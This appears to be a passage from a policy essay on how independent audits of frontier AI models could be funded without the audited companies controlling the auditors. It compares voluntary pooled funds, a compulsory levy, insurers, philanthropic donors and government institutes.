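The Accord wouldn't clearly prevent this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Another auditor, writing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues that a credible market would also keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers work for firms that could gain from stricter entry rules, but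 the gap they describe is real. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one of the Accord's terms as "police yourselves". The companies hire the auditors, so they will presumably pay them as well.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual third-party audit of catastrophic risks from 2028. The law requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies but names no body to decide who meets those conditions, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

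If "financially independent" meant taking no money from frontier companies, an auditor funded by their audit fees would not qualify. A looser reading would allow the fees but forbid other ties, such as shares or consulting contracts. Kalkar and colleagues record no levy or public fund in the law, so the looser reading, with the companies paying for audits, seems more likely.

California's SB 813, adopted in September 2026, lets a state agency designate organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods, but does not require developers to use one. Illinois will require audits but will have no official list of auditors. It could use California's list, though it would still have to decide who chooses from it.

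The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers one way to comply with the EU's AI Act and, according to Tech Policy Press, sets out when independent assessment is required. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that developers whose models could pose "systemic risks" must also give external evaluators free access for testing. Evaluators still need a grant or a fee to pay their staff. The EU's AI Office is still deciding what qualifications and independence to expect of evaluators.

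### The AI Assessment Fund

In July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press a shared AI Assessment Fund, through which companies would pay for assessments without choosing the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding companies and provide the first money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. Each company would then contribute in proportion to its investment in general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie suggest a rate of 0.05% of the relevant capital spending, which they estimate would come to roughly $10 million to $50 million for each leading company. Foundations could also contribute.

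An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set requirements for assessors, such as good internal security and a record of finding faults in AI systems, and keep a list of approved methods. The fund would choose an assessor for each job and pay it directly. After a set period, the assessor would have to switch to assessing a different company. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

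The fund would have plenty of money. At Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate of $300,000 to $600,000 for a basic audit, even the smallest contribution would pay for at least 16. But the formula needs work, because a developer that rents its computing may report far less capital spending than one that builds data centres, even if they train equally powerful models. A charge based on total computing costs would be harder to avoid.

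Pooling would make it harder for a company to punish an evaluator. Suppose five companies contribute $120 million to a fund, including $50 million from the largest contributor, and an evaluator publishes a harsh report on that company. If the company paid the evaluator directly, it could quietly hire someone else the next year. With a pool, it would have to withdraw from the fund, taking away 42% of the fund's income. The evaluator might lose work, but so might everyone else the fund pays, and the public would see which company had left and when.

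The companies would still have influence wherever they wanted the same things. They compete over whose model looks safest, but they may all prefer narrow tests, short reports and generous protection for trade secrets, and a pool would give them one place to ask for these. If its governors left deception off the list of approved methods, an evaluator that disagreed might have no other buyer, whereas an evaluator that sold to each company separately could lose one customer and keep the rest.

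Pooling therefore reduces a company's influence over its own report and shifts much of the remaining influence to the pool's governors. The Forum's role makes the choice of governors especially important, because whoever provides the first money can shape the founding rules. Koivula and Tlaie cite the AI Safety Fund as a precedent for outside management, but only in its initial arrangement under the Meridian Institute. The Forum could reasonably bring the companies together and collect their money, but it shouldn't appoint the first directors or write the list of methods.

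A voluntary fund also needs protection against contributors leaving. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund six years of its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms. Meta can't take the money back after a ruling it dislikes. But it has since topped up the trust, and the board can't continue indefinitely unless Meta keeps doing so. Companies in an assessment fund could likewise pay several years in advance, though they could still leave once those years were over.

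### A compulsory levy

In a November 2026 paper, Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring companies to pay into a common fund, which they could not leave. The fund would pay independent verification organisations, which are licensed bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Companies would pay in advance, on a sliding scale that reflected the work involved. An oversight body would decide which organisations qualified. A separately governed fund administrator would collect the money, choose a qualified organisation for each job and pay it. Neither companies nor evaluators would help govern the administrator.

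Evaluators would bid for work by submitting a test plan. A committee would first check each bidder's expertise, staffing and security, then compare prices only among the bids that passed. Its members would serve fixed terms and disclose their conflicts of interest. The committee could rotate jobs among equally good bidders. The company under test could object to an evaluator by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but couldn't pick a replacement.

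The administrator would pay the evaluator for completing agreed stages, such as collecting the data or submitting the final assessment. The amount wouldn't depend on how many failures the evaluator found or whether the result was favourable, so the administrator wouldn't need to see the findings. If a company withheld evidence, the evaluator could report that there was too little to reach a conclusion, so the company wouldn't pass by default.

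The case for the whole arrangement is less established than the case for its parts, because none of the existing models Kalkar and colleagues draw on combines a compulsory levy with an outside body that assigns the tester.

| Existing model | Who pays | What the money buys | Main difference from the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Listed companies and broker-dealers, by law | Oversight of auditors | Companies still hire and pay their own auditors |
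| "Skilled person" reviews by Britain's financial regulator | The firm under review | A review that the regulator requires | The firm sometimes appoints the reviewer |
| US drug-review fees | Drug companies, by law | Government review of trial results | Companies still pay for the trials |
| International Accord on garment factories | Brands that sign up, on a sliding scale | Workplace safety programmes | Brands can decline to sign |
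| Health Effects Institute | The US government and vehicle makers | Research on air pollution | It studies a shared problem, so it needn't judge one company |

The drug fees are a useful warning because sponsors can influence trials before the regulator sees any results. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors is closer to the proposal, but the money in its central fund didn't come from a levy on the plants.

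The proposal would also put the fund administrator inside the oversight body, although with separate governors. An evaluator that offended the oversight body might then worry about both its licence and its income. Putting the administrator in a separate institution would cost more, but would give evaluators less reason to worry. Evaluators should at least be able to appeal to someone outside both the administrator and the oversight body.

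The public might learn less from a levy-funded evaluation than from some grant-funded ones. The full report would go to the company and the oversight body, and to a regulator or court if corrective action were needed. The public would get only a statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and the limits of the work. METR published much more than that about Anthropic, even after heavy redactions. A levy should also pay for publishing the evaluator's reasoning, and someone other than the company should decide what to redact.

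Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that could benefit from a larger evaluation market. The proposal still deserves attention because it gives the company little control over the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want a similar safeguard, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. That body could supervise auditors even if companies still paid them directly, so legislators could create it before they agreed on a levy.

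### Insurers, customers and AVERI's donors

Insurers could pay for tests because a bad model may cost them money. An insurer that covers a hospital against AI failures wants to know how often the hospital's system fails, and would lose money if a test understated the rate. Kahn reports that insurers could require audits before writing policies, and that large customers and investors might also demand audits. Desai describes a new product that combines an established security examination with certification to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and includes quarterly retesting.

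But an insurer has a financial interest in preventing only the losses it covers. Suppose a system has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 million loss and a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, and the policy pays at most $100 million. The insurer's expected payout is $600,000 a year, while the total expected harm is $10.5 million. The insurer bears about 6% of that harm, mostly from the smaller accident. It has good reason to pay for tests of ordinary failures, but little reason to spend much on tests for the disaster. Koivula and Tlaie argue that AI's systemic risks are hard to insure and that insurance will work only if the law makes clear who is liable.

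Customers have a similarly narrow interest. A bank that buys a chatbot may pay to learn whether the chatbot answers clients correctly, but the bank gains little from sharing the results with other banks. It also rarely has the developer's records, which it may need to understand a failure.

Insurers already help to fund advocacy for audits. Miles Brundage, who led *Frontier AI Auditing* and used to work on policy at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) alongside the paper. The nonprofit promotes audits and works on standards for them, but doesn't conduct them. At its launch it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years, enough for about 14 months of planned spending.

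AVERI's donors include Coefficient Giving, Halcyon Futures, several individuals, and current and former employees of frontier companies below executive level. They also include the AI Underwriting Company, which is a specialist insurer, and Fathom, which promotes independent verification organisations. Two of the survey's authors work for the insurer and one works for Fathom. The survey recommends that governments require frontier companies that sell to them to carry explicit AI insurance, which would probably bring AI insurers more business.

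This doesn't make the recommendation wrong, and according to the survey, not all of its authors endorse every claim. AVERI's conflicts are also milder than an evaluator's, since it doesn't pass or fail models. But whoever writes audit standards affects every later audit, so AVERI should publish each donor's share of its income, as Transluce does for donations from AI companies' employees.

### The risks of government money

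A government institute can test a model without needing the developer as a customer. It may also have classified knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks, which no foundation could buy. Public money can also support testing on a scale few donors would match. Britain's institute, for example, has £66 million a year.

Political direction is the obvious danger, since ministers often want the companies to succeed. Fortune (2026) reports that in May President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on AI oversight because he disliked its text, telling reporters that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead over China and others. He later signed a version that the government described as voluntary collaboration with the companies. The episode shows how quickly one politician's view can change official evaluators' powers, although it concerned an order rather than an institute's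 findings.

Public funders can also steer evaluation by choosing what to test, even if every published score is accurate. A government worried about foreign rivals may pay for tests of Chinese models and ask fewer questions about its own contractors. Its opponents might fund only tests for bias against their supporters.

A sudden cut can be as damaging to a public institute as losing a main donor is to a nonprofit. If the government cuts an institute's £60 million annual budget by 30% at midyear, when half of it has been spent, the institute loses £18 million of its remaining £30 million and has to shrink its remaining work by 60%. The damage can spread to nonprofits such as METR, which gets some of its money from public bodies.

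Legislators can reduce these risks by approving several years of funding at once, giving the director a fixed term and requiring the institute to publish its results by a set date. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to protect their oversight body from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps, and note that it needn't be a government agency. But a body outside government that handles compulsory fees still needs a public authority to approve its budget, and that authority is subject to the same political pressures.

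### What grants would still need to pay for

Compulsory audits would let foundations stop subsidising routine tests of rich companies, but auditors can only use methods that exist. Brundage and colleagues consider their two highest levels of assurance not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and want philanthropists, governments and companies to pay for the research needed. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators disclose when no reliable method exists for answering a question. Foundations could use those disclosures to choose which research to fund.

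The new laws also leave many harms uncovered. Illinois's audits and the two federal proposals that Kalkar and colleagues describe concern catastrophic risks. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated would allow government action only against an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from an AI-enabled weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. That bill would not cover a medical chatbot that gives worse advice to poorer patients, however many people used it.

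Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, has focused on largely the same catastrophic risks that these laws cover. If companies start paying for that work in 2028, the foundation could move money to neglected harms or fund tests of catastrophic risk that are more demanding than the law requires. Either would be useful, but continuing to fund work that audits already cover would mostly save the companies money.

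Auditors' work also needs checking. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers all fund public analysis of audit quality. Foundations without AI holdings should take the lead, because an AI company that funds this analysis is helping to evaluate its own auditors. If each of the Accord's six signatories had one audit a year, having a second team repeat two of them at $1 million each would cost $2 million. The companies would have to give that team access, so a law that requires audits should also require companies to accept some repeats. Until then, a foundation could pay experts to compare auditors' published methods and to check after each serious incident whether an audit had missed the warning signs.

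Some evaluation work has no willing client. A levy might be hard to collect from a foreign developer that gives its model away, even though criminals can use that model as easily as an American one. No company will commission a study of whether the industry's standard tests are too easy, and a fund administrator may not want a study that questions how it awards contracts. Foundations would do better to keep their money outside the pool, because they would have trouble paying for such studies independently once they had contributed it.

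New evaluators also need money before anyone will hire them. Rotation means little if only three organisations can do a job, and an evaluator can't build a track record without staff. A levy could eventually pay for this, and Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of their proposed levy for training and new entrants. But Illinois's audits begin in 2028 and no levy yet exists, so foundations have about a year to help new groups become good enough to compete.
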